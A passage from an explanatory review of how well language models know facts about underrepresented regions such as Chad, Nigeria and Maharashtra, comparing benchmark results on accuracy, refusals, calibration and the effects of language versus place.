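Models have improved a great deal since these tests, which could in principle have closed the gap. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026) reports results for 34 more recent models. Each of its 9,045 questions calls for a list of facts, such as the songs by one artist that received a certain nomination. Answers are given an F1 score from 0 to 100, which falls when a list leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones. Among models that answered without reasoning first, GPT-5.4 scored highest with 36.5, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 35.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did reason first, scored 60.7.

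Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about the Americas and Europe. When the researchers gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page behind each question, overall scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Most failures therefore came from facts the models could not recall, although smaller models also had trouble putting lists together.

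The African questions are a poor sample of the continent. Egypt and South Africa have 120 each, while 11 other African countries share 44 and the rest, including Chad, have none. Since Egypt and South Africa are among the better documented countries in Africa, the gap for thinly documented ones is probably wider. But the question writers were free to choose their subjects, so the questions about Africa may be more obscure than the others. All the questions are in English, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran accept that they can't separate missing knowledge of a region from a lack of English text about it.

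Afolabi and colleagues, who found a gap of about 30 points in English in their Nigerian results, also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on questions about 54 African countries. It answered 40.1% correctly, ranging from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. It did better on the British and American questions than on those about any African country.

Its results also varied greatly by subject. On the African questions it got 97.7% right on politics and 95.8% on culture, which left little room for a gap on those subjects, but only 26.0% on statistics. A strong model may know who governs Chad and still get the country's fertility rate wrong. The overall score of 40.1% depends heavily on how many of the questions are about statistics, so it doesn't show that the model knows less than half of what people in these countries might ask.

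Overall scores hardly reflect such gaps, because the tests contain few questions about these regions. In ListQA, 78% of the questions are about the United States and about 3% are about Africa. OpenAI's SimpleQA has a similar bias. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that 362 of SimpleQA's questions (8.4%) refer to the Global South, and 128 of those are about Colombia.

### Which countries models know least about

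Income may explain which countries models do badly on, but the evidence is not straightforward. Almeida and colleagues compared models' average accuracy on each country's events before 2023 with its gross domestic product (GDP). For questions in English, the Spearman correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers conclude that models recall more about wealthier countries.

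However, they used total GDP, which measures the size of an economy and not how rich its people are, so India ranks above Canada. The correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income per head, schooling and life expectancy, was weaker at 0.55, and the correlation with population was only 0.15. Countries with large economies attract more international news coverage, so total GDP may mainly be a rough indicator of how much data there is about a country.

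Moayeri and colleagues found much weaker correlations. Neither total GDP nor population was closely related to the size of the errors. The strongest correlation was with output per worker, at −0.40, so errors tended to be smaller where workers produced more. The order of averaging probably explains part of the disagreement. Moayeri and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for every combination of model and statistic and then averaged the results, and random errors weaken each of those correlations. Almeida and colleagues first averaged over nine models, which removes much of the noise. The subject may also matter, because the World Bank publishes the same table of statistics for every country, whereas the amount of news about a country varies enormously.

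Wikipedia's lists of events show that this variation has little to do with population. For the period covered by TiEBe, they contain 961 events for New Zealand, which had 4.6 million people in 2015. They contain 185 for the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had 81 million people, and 206 for Ethiopia, which had 104 million.

Other results also fit differences in data coverage better than a simple North-South divide. In ListQA, most models did better on South America than on any other region outside the United States. Two thirds of the South American questions are about Brazil, a large, well-documented country in the Global South.

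Gaps also exist between famous cities in powerful countries. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used open map data to write multiple-choice questions about places and roads in Beijing, London and New York. All seven models with results for all three cities did best on New York. Even Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, got 49% right on New York, compared with 45% on Beijing and 40% on London. Random guessing would give about 35%. Wang and colleagues also report lower accuracy in less represented areas.

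### A test on which Africa came out ahead

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, found the reverse of the usual gap in a test of four open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3). The questions asked for statistics about artificial intelligence in different countries, such as the number of AI research papers, patents or laws. Hung had about 2,990 correct values, each for one statistic in one country and year, and asked each model for every value in three different wordings, for a total of 35,880 queries.

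He counted an answer as accurate if it came within 10% of the correct value. Any other figure counted as a fabrication, even one that missed by 11%. By this standard, 27.4% of the answers were accurate and 71.8% were fabrications. The regions came out in an unexpected order:

| Region | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Africa | 35.1% |
| Americas | 30.2% |
| Asia | 28.1% |
| Europe | 24.4% |
| Oceania | 23.5% |

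After Hung adjusted for the model, the year and the theme of the question, the odds of a fabrication were still only 0.52 times as high for Africa as for Europe (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.71), so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 75 of every 100 answers about Europe are fabrications, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The odds for Africa would then be 1.56 to 1, or about 61 fabrications in every 100 answers. All four models were also more accurate for the Global South as a whole than for the Global North.

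Hung does not conclude that models know Africa better than Europe. His first explanation is that a tolerance of 10% favours countries with small values. In his hypothetical example, a model passes if it puts a poor country's AI publications at 40 when the correct number is 44, but fails if it puts the American total at 12,000 when the correct number is 15,000.

This example does not support the explanation. The first answer is 9% too low and the second is 20% too low, so the model was more accurate about the poor country. An answer for the United States that was also 9% too low, about 13,600, would have passed. A percentage tolerance is equally strict for large and small values, except for very small whole numbers, where it is stricter. If the correct number is 4, the answer must be between 3.6 and 4.4, so 4 is the only whole number that passes.

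Small values could still have helped, because they are easier to guess. A country with hardly any AI patents has only a few plausible counts, and zero is often a good guess. Hung's data include the number of AI-related laws that each of 124 countries enacted, and most of them had probably enacted none. A model that answers "zero" whenever it has read nothing about such a law would be right about most of these countries, and the test would count its correct guesses as knowledge.

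This indicator and the one yes-or-no question, whether a country has published a national AI strategy, cannot explain the whole pattern, because together they supply at most about 190 of the 2,990 values. Counts of publications and patents are a more likely explanation because they could supply nearly half. If small counts are easy to guess, accuracy should be higher for earlier years, when there was less AI research to count. In Hung's results, accuracy did fall from 30.7% for 2010 to 25.3% for 2016, though other things may have caused the fall. He does not report how many of the correct values were zero, so this explanation remains an inference.

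Hung's second explanation is more convincing. Not every country has data for every indicator, so the models answered different questions about different regions. His example is the computing power used to train AI models, for which only 22 countries have figures. Answers about computing power and model size were accurate 1.8% of the time. But these questions make up less than 4% of the test, and leaving them out would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

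Business surveys probably matter more. Three indicators give the share of companies that analyse large datasets or have suffered security breaches. They cover 34 to 36 countries, most of them probably European, and could supply up to about 530 values. Such percentages are hard to guess within a tenth of the correct value, and the models faced few, if any, of these questions about Africa. Hung's adjustment for theme does not fully solve the problem, because indicators within the same theme also cover different countries.

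A fairer test would compare regions one indicator at a time, leave out the zeros, and compare each model with a simple rule, such as always giving the regional average. Without such checks, Hung's results are weak evidence that models know more about Africa, but they do show that a gap can reverse when the questions change. Wording also affected accuracy, which was 23.5% when the question asked for the figure and 31.7% when it asked how the country compared with its region. That difference is almost as large as the one between Africa and Europe.

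*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tests everyday knowledge, reports a second exception. One model it tested, Velvet-14B, got 66% of the questions about Africa right and 59% of those about Europe, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the test has 4,288 questions about Europe and only 341 about Africa, and people who write a few trivia questions about a distant continent may choose its best-known facts. An accuracy gap depends on how hard the questions are as well as on what the model knows, and only questions of the same kind for each country can separate these two effects.

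### What happens when a model declines to answer

Most of these tests either discard refusals or mix them with errors, so they can't show whether models recognise what they don't know:

| Test | What happens to a refusal |
|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues | Left out of the results |
| Almeida and colleagues | Counts as wrong |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | Earns no credit |
| Hung | Has its own category |

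Moayeri and colleagues told the models to reply only with a number, but their program found no usable number in 11.1% of cases. They checked a sample of these by hand and found that in 85% the model had declined, written nonsense or otherwise failed to give a usable figure. They excluded every case where the program found no usable number. The published errors don't show whether models declined more often on poor countries. If they did, the remaining answers would be the ones they were readiest to give, and the true gap in knowledge would be larger than the reported one. If they declined equally often everywhere, they gave no extra warning where their errors were largest.

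Counting refusals as errors also makes a cautious model look ignorant. In TiEBe, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 scored low partly because it often refused to answer, even about events from before its training data ended. Qwen2-72B lost more accuracy than any other model when the questions were not in English, mostly because it refused to answer. Most of the models also refused more often about events from 2023 to 2025, which showed some awareness of when their training data ended. But Almeida and colleagues report refusals by period, which doesn't show whether models also refused more often about Ethiopia than about France.

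In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label statements from the news as true, false or unclear. They used 50 statements from each of six regions, all from before the end of the models' training data. They counted "unclear" as wrong, so caution could lower a model's score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 labelled 96% of the North American statements correctly and 64% of the African ones. Averaged over four model versions, accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the Global North than for the Global South.

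By June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on the African statements had fallen to 48%. Over the same months, the number of true statements it marked as unclear rose from 9 to 42, out of 150 across all regions. The number of false statements it labelled as true fell from 27 to 21. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore came from more cautious labelling. Mirza and colleagues do not break down the unclear labels by region, so the extent of this effect on the African statements is unknown.

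Hung did separate refusals from errors, but fewer than 0.1% of his four models' answers were refusals for lack of information. The basic question had asked for a number only "if the information is available to you". Another 0.4% of answers gave a vague description instead of a figure. The models' hallucination rate was therefore about 99%. By contrast, only 11.4% of the small model's answers in Hung's earlier audit contained a figure, according to *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026).

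Moayeri and colleagues looked at one signal of confidence other than refusal, self-consistency, by asking each question five times. For most statistics, the answers varied more for countries with larger errors, but the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4. It was 0.75 for population and close to zero for output per worker. Variation between answers was therefore too weak a warning of larger errors to rely on for most statistics.

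Some answers also gave false reassurance by citing a source, although the prompt asked only for a number. Answers that cited a source were no more accurate than the others. Moayeri and colleagues could directly check the 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank against its data, and the average error in those answers was 0.465.

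## Three answers to whether self-knowledge is worse too

Models get more facts wrong about Chad than about France, but they could still be equally good at recognising their errors. There are three main views on this. On the *compounding view*, models are more ignorant and more overconfident about underrepresented regions. On the *difficulty view*, their confidence is unreliable on hard questions about any region, and questions about some regions are harder for them. On the *tracking view*, their confidence falls roughly as much as their accuracy, so they know less about underrepresented regions but are no more overconfident.

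Hardly anyone has defended any of these views about regions specifically. Most of the arguments concern obscure facts in general, and most of the measurements compare languages, so the conclusions may not always apply to regions.

### The compounding view

The compounding view concerns subjects a model has read only a little about, where a few mentions are enough to prompt an answer but too few to make it right. A model that has read nothing about a subject has little to build an answer from, and one that has read a great deal can usually answer correctly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, argue that obscure but real subjects put a model in a "dangerous middle zone" between the two. For example, a model may have read enough news to know that Chad has a parliament and what Chadian surnames look like. If someone asks who chairs the parliament's finance committee, it can produce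 a believable name without having read the right one.

This argument alone doesn't single out any region, because a model may also have read very little about a remote French village. The compounding view must also explain why a model's confidence would be wrong more often on Chad than on equally obscure facts about France. The best candidate explanation is that "Chad" appears in many maps, football results and lists of countries, so a model has often seen the name even if it has read few details about the country. It has rarely seen the French village's name, which may make it more cautious.

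Some measurements suggest that self-knowledge is worse too. Kale found much worse calibration on local Marathi questions than on translated ones, but warns that the two sets differ in more than locality. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports that when models moved from English to other languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8. This mismatch is small and comes from changing the language rather than the region.

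### The difficulty view

On hard multiple-choice questions, many right answers are lucky guesses, and a model has no information that distinguishes them from unlucky ones. Its confidence would therefore be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on any hard question, whether it is about France or Chad.

Hard questions can also make a model look biased when it treats every region alike. Suppose it answers easy questions with 90% confidence and gets 90% right, and answers hard questions with 60% confidence but gets only 30% right. These figures are the same for both countries, but 80% of the questions about France are easy and only 20% of those about Chad:

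| | France | Chad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 42% |
| Average confidence | 84% | 66% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | 24 points |

A tester would find the model four times as overconfident about Chad as about France, even though on any one hard question it is no more overconfident about Chad. If the compounding view were right, the model would be more than 60% confident on hard questions about Chad, say 75%, and still 30% accurate.

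Grimbly tests this explanation on African languages but does not endorse it. It finds that confidence also ranks answers to the hardest English questions poorly, but the data can't separate the effect of weaker confidence from that of harder questions.

On the difficulty view, a region can affect self-knowledge only by making questions harder. Thin data may still be to blame, since it may be what makes the questions hard.

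### The tracking view

Training rewards a model for spreading its probability over many possible answers when it has little information, so unfamiliar material should lower its confidence as well as its accuracy. This is consistent with the seen-once argument, because an ideal model can be far less accurate about one region than another and still be well calibrated on both.

The clearest support comes from Fadli and colleagues, who publicly predicted, before opening their test data, that the classifier Jev would be worse calibrated in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian. Instead, Jev's confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy. But the test asked Jev to label the sentiment or emotion of a sentence, which requires understanding the language, not recalling facts about a place.

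*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was more underconfident in other languages than in English. In English, its average confidence was 23.8 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, compared with an average of 6.3 points in the other languages. So even when a model is not overconfident on average, its confidence can be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

### How a model recognises a name

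The compounding and tracking views both depend on how a model responds to something unfamiliar. Researchers have partly traced this process inside models by looking for *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only on known subjects, and others almost only on unknown ones. One "known" feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, while an "unknown" feature responded to the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The same features distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four types.

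To test whether these features affect a model's behaviour, the researchers changed them while the chat version of Gemma answered questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined almost every question. When they removed that feature, it declined far fewer. In one example, strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

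Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, and features for known subjects suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model apologised and said it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the "known" features suppressed them and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

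If the same mechanism applies to places, an unfamiliar name should make a model more cautious, as the tracking view predicts. Asked about the mayor of a small Chadian town, the model would keep to its default and decline to answer.

The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ferrando and colleagues left out subjects that the model half knew, so we can learn little from their experiment about the cases that matter most to the compounding view.

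The features may also affect refusals more than a model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects, and strengthening the features changed its answer only slightly. A model could therefore decline questions about unfamiliar places more often without giving lower percentages when asked how confident it is.

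### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

The same mechanism can fail if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too.

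A model could fail in the same way on a question about Chad's fertility rate. The model recognises "Chad", which may suppress the default refusal even though the model has never learned the figure. This would fit the compounding view. Most of the factual-knowledge tests described earlier name a country, so they may mainly measure how models behave when the name is familiar. Models might be more cautious in a test about small towns or local officials. None of the experiments on these features compared regions, so this is a prediction.

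*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that errors about familiar names are harder to detect. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B over 12,000 sentences to complete, such as ones about where a person was born. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant the error depended on something the model associated with the name. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" would be such an error, because the two names often appear together in the model's training data. A small change meant the model had mostly guessed without using the name.

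Existing methods for detecting errors from a model's internal state or confidence worked well on guesses that did not depend on the name, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama. On errors that depended on the name, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Internally, these errors looked much like correct recall.

Cheang and colleagues also sorted the subjects by their Wikipedia page views. These are the results for Llama:

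| Completions | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, based on associations with the name | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, mostly independent of the name | 94% | 34% |

Only about one in a hundred errors on the least viewed subjects came from associations with the name, compared with nearly three in ten on the most viewed. Errors about obscure subjects were much more common but mostly easier to detect, which supports the tracking view. This is weaker support when questions name a country, because a country is a popular subject even if its hospitals and elections are not.

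An internal signal that a name is unfamiliar helps users only if it changes the model's answer. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) replaced real names in short factual prompts with invented ones from similar backgrounds, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether the name was real. For models with more than two billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.9. Yet the models strongly preferred specific answers for invented names too, even when the researchers offered vaguer alternatives that were correct.

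A person who doesn't know Chad's fertility rate could still say that it is among the highest in the world. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that models have the information they need to give this kind of safer answer but don't use it. However, they tested the Pythia models, which have had no post-training to make them decline questions, so chatbots may do better. Aijaz and colleagues' results on Arab culture suggest that the problem doesn't disappear after post-training, because the models they tested also had strong internal signals that often did not show in their answers.

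### Invented things and obscure ones

If the middle zone exists, models should decline to answer more often when they have read nothing about a subject than when they have read a little. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from their main benchmark of long conversations. For artworks and research papers, they used the same templates to write 50 questions about real but obscure items and 50 about invented ones. The obscure artworks came from lesser-known artists with work in local galleries, and the obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations.

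Models declined to answer more often on the invented items and did worse on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains no consistent trace of an invented item but some traces of an obscure real one. Those traces give a guess some chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues had already argued that training rewards such guesses.

Another possible explanation is that invented titles are easy to spot because they sound made up, in which case the model would be recognising a style and not a gap in its knowledge. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 declined far more often with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. A model's caution in the middle zone therefore isn't fixed by its training data alone.

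The test also provides little evidence about places. Its geography questions covered only invented or extremely obscure facts, such as the height of a mountain that does not exist. It had no matching questions about real but thinly documented places. A version that compared regions would use the same questions for real Chadian towns, invented Chadian towns and equally obscure French towns.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) seems at first to contradict Fan and colleagues. Jung and Gonen built over 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, keeping only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common things. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, refusal rates for invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare things, but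 at only 0.31 with those for common things. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented things can stand in for rare ones in tests.

But a correlation doesn't show that the refusal rates are equal. If every model's refusal rate were 20 percentage points lower for rare things than for invented ones, the correlation could still be perfect. The two results are compatible because a model that is cautious about invented things may also be more cautious than other models about rare ones, yet still answer too many questions about them.

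Jung and Gonen also found that six small open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Gemma 3 12B placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. Ordinary questions about a country resemble the second kind, because someone who asks for Chad's literacy rate in 2019 assumes there is a figure to report.

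### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions about how models handle underrepresented regions compared with well-documented ones. Here, two questions are *equally hard* if models get them right equally often.

| View | ECE | Ranking at equal difficulty | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Higher, because of overconfidence | Worse | Higher, even on equally hard questions |
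| Difficulty | Higher overall, but similar on equally hard questions | Similar | Higher overall, but similar on equally hard questions |
| Tracking | Similar | Similar, if lower confidence also marks the right answers to doubt | Similar or lower |

The compounding view and the difficulty view both predict a higher ECE or hallucination rate for underrepresented regions when the questions about them are harder, so only a comparison of equally hard questions can distinguish the two. It also matters whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, since none of the three views predicts more underconfidence about underrepresented regions. Calibration may also support the tracking view while ranking gets worse.

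Under both the compounding and difficulty views, someone in Chad gets more wrong answers and too few warnings, but the remedies differ. If the difficulty view is right, developers could use the plentiful hard questions about rich countries to teach models when to hold back, and the improvement should carry over to questions about Chad. Adding text about Chad would also help by making some questions easier.

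If the compounding view is right, methods tested only on well-documented places would leave part of the problem unsolved, so developers would also need to test them with questions about the affected regions. Adding a little text about Chad could do harm at first, by making more names familiar before the model has learned the facts about them. Training models to decline to answer might also work less well. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they would otherwise get wrong, the refusal rate reached 82% for errors that were mostly independent of the subject's name, but only 33% for errors based on associations with the name.

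## Whether the language or the place causes the trouble

Someone in the Indian state of Maharashtra who asks a chatbot about a local politician will often ask in Marathi. If the model gives a confident wrong answer, it may handle Marathi poorly, or its training data may have included too little about the place. The remedies differ, because improving the model's Marathi would not help if it never learned the fact.

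Kale's October 2026 study is the most direct recent attempt to separate the effects of language and place on models' confidence. At first sight, the results clearly point to place rather than language.

### The Marathi test

Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three sets of questions. The first was 750 English questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia collection, and the second was the same questions translated into Marathi by Google Translate. The third was the 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. Like the second set, it is in Marathi, but it requires local knowledge.

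Both models estimated their chance of being right twice, before answering and after seeing their own answer. These are the expected calibration errors:

| | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
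| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. It did affect Claude, whose ECE rose by about 0.05, probably too much to be chance. But both models did far worse on the local questions. Based on the confidence they gave before answering, GPT-5.4's ECE was twice as high on these as on the translated trivia, and Claude's was three times as high.

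Showing each model its own answer reduced its ECE on the local questions by about a third but made no real difference on trivia. This may be because a question about a politician's travels seems easy until the model has to name a city.

The results for ranking are less clear. AUROC on the local questions was 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude before they answered, both close to chance, and 0.579 and 0.616 afterwards. However, GPT-5.4 also ranked its answers to English trivia poorly, with an AUROC of 0.567 before answering and 0.606 after. With only 201 questions, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.5 is at least 0.08 in either direction, so GPT-5.4's small drops from English trivia to local questions could easily be noise. Claude's drops were larger, at 0.098 and 0.087, but still about the size of the margin of error. The test is therefore good evidence that calibration was worse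 on the local questions, but weak evidence that ranking was worse.

### What else differed between the questions

As Kale warns, the gap "cannot be attributed to locality alone". Apart from locality, the most important difference between the local and translated questions is probably how obscure they are. One local question asks which city Bachchu Kadu, the leader of a small regional party, was touring in 2023. The accepted answer is Solapur. Another asks in which part of the city of Nashik an environmental court halted tree-felling in 2022. Many people in Maharashtra couldn't answer either question, and a question about which town an Ohio state senator toured would be just as hard for most Americans. Kadu may also have toured more than one city that year, so a model could name a city he did tour and still be marked wrong.

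Obscurity alone could produce these results. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on every question. If it gets 75% of trivia questions and 53% of local questions right, its ECE is 0.20 on the first set and 0.42 on the second, close to GPT-5.4's figures for confidence stated before answering. The model would also have an ECE of 0.42 on any set of American questions that it got 53% right.

Kale's other English results show that ECE can be this high without Marathi or an unfamiliar place. On English logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.483 before answering and 0.286 after, and Claude's was 0.341 before and 0.472 after. Most of these figures match or exceed those for the local questions. However, puzzles test reasoning, so they aren't directly comparable to questions about facts. The models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on the puzzles, with AUROCs between 0.68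 and 0.77.

The models were more likely overconfident than underconfident on the local questions, but this isn't certain. Kale reports neither their accuracy nor their average confidence on that set, and ECE doesn't show which of the two was higher. In 200 wrong answers that annotators examined, confidence generally fell once the model had answered. If it also fell on the local questions, underconfident models should have moved further from their actual accuracy, raising ECE, but ECE fell.

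*MSQA* (2026) also found overconfidence on questions that native speakers wrote about local culture. Most of the models it tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The ECE was 0.341 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next. These figures cover only cultural questions, so they don't show whether the models would be better calibrated on equally hard general questions.

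Some smaller differences could also have affected Kale's comparison. TriviaQA has been public since 2017, so the models may have seen its questions and answers in training. Graders gave partial credit on the local questions, while a program scored the trivia questions by matching answers.

The language itself may be harder in one Marathi set than in the other. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* compared translations of the same test items by people and by a language model. On the reading test Belebele, models got 98.8% right on the English originals, 97.7% on the language model's translations and 94.1% on the human translations. The language model's translations were probably easier because they stay closer to the English. The comparison didn't include Google Translate, but if its Marathi is also close to English, results on the translated trivia would understate how much trouble ordinary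 Marathi causes. The local questions, which Marathi speakers wrote, would then be harder partly because of their language.

Kale also never asked the local questions in English, so the study can't show whether the models would have been as poorly calibrated on the same facts in their strongest language.

### Asking about the place in English

Other studies have tested models on the same place in both languages, but measured only accuracy. *Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) used 200 questions, mostly about Indian history, geography, politics, literature and economics, in English and 19 Indian languages. A large Llama model graded the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.24 in English, 4.11 in Marathi and 4.32 in Hindi, so language hardly mattered for the strongest model that answered in all three. It mattered more for the small model Gemma 2 2B, which averaged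 3.11 in English and 2.65 in Marathi.

Even GPT-4o sometimes got a fact right only in English. When Rohera and colleagues asked in English who edited the first Marathi newspaper, it correctly named Balshastri Jambhekar, but in Marathi it named someone else and dated the newspaper more than a century too late. The study's published scores for Odia and Urdu are identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

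The Nigerian study by Afolabi and colleagues gives a fuller answer because it varied both the language and the country. These are the average shares of correct answers for its eight models:

| Language of the question | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Yorùbá | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% |
| Yorùbá as a share of English | 56% | 56% | 53% |

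Models answered fewer questions about Nigeria correctly in English than questions about Britain or the United States. Switching to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by many more percentage points for Britain and the United States than for Nigeria. As a proportion of the English score, however, the loss was almost the same for all three countries, at a little under half, so the language and the place seem to have separate effects.

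The effect of language varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On questions about Britain and America, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did nearly as well in the four Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy. On questions about Nigeria, GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English and averaged 27% in the Nigerian languages. Missing knowledge limited the strongest models much more than language did.

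Afolabi and colleagues also asked questions in the Nigerian languages and requested the answers in English. This changed average accuracy by less than two points in every language, which shows that writing the answer in Yorùbá was not the difficulty. The same models got 20.1% right when the question was in English and 11.2% when it was in Yorùbá, so they must know some facts that they do not recall when asked in Yorùbá. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact.

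Whether language or place matters more also depends on the kind of fact. Afolabi and colleagues note that an earlier test of everyday culture in 15 African languages found that language was the larger obstacle. They suggest that the web describes everyday culture fairly well, so models know about it but have trouble using that knowledge in another language. Official statistics are mostly in tables in PDF reports, which models seem to learn from poorly.

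Kale's models are comparable to the stronger ones in the Nigerian study, so they might not have answered the local Marathi questions much better in English. But none of these accuracy results shows whether the models would have been as overconfident in English.

### Local detail in a well-documented country

The United States is a check on Kale's result because few countries have been written about more. If models were good at recognising what they do and don't know about local American facts, poor results on Maharashtra would look more like an effect of the place.

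*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. About 6,100 came from official statistics, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote the rest from local news reports and discussions on the online forum Reddit. The researchers' instructions to o3 included examples of suitable questions, such as which consulting firm a city had hired to review its zoning, a detail about as obscure as a regional politician's tour.

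Models did badly on these questions too. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, answering 52.5% of the non-numerical questions correctly. GPT-4.1 got 47.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 39.7%. Numerical answers had to be within 2% of the correct figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this 12.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 6.2%. Almost no one could answer some of these questions, such as what percentage of a county's cropland farmers fertilised in 2022.

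The prompts allowed models to say they were unsure, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every numerical question. Their hallucination rate was therefore 100%, and about 94% of GPT-4.1's answers were wrong. The older GPT-4o answered only 40% of the questions.

Gao and colleagues also measured the correlation between each model's stated confidence on the non-numerical questions and whether its answer was right. It ranged from −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.43 for GPT-4o. Assuming that confidence scores follow a bell curve, these correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.45 and 0.77. Kale's AUROCs for the local Marathi questions, 0.579 and 0.616 after answering, fall well inside that range. A model's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to whether it is right about local facts, even when the questions are in English and about the United States.

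This fits the difficulty view, but there may be little written about some of these counties. The same results could then show how a lack of data affects a model's self-knowledge, whichever country the place is in. Comparing rural and urban counties would help separate the two explanations, and the test has enough questions for this, with 3,793 about rural counties and 6,823 about urban ones. The comparison would be fair only if the rural and urban questions were equally hard.

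Gao and colleagues blame the design of current models, because larger ones often did no better than smaller ones. Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter version got 27.3% of the non-numerical questions right, and its 32-billion-parameter version got 27.7%. A simpler explanation is that the training data rarely mentions the facts being asked about, since earlier work on trivia also found that larger models were only a little better on obscure subjects.

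### When only the language changes

The effect of language on confidence is easier to establish, because a tester can translate a question and leave everything else the same. *Beyond the Final Layer* (October 2025) tested eight families of open models this way, using human translations of exam questions in 15 languages and of a reading test in 122.

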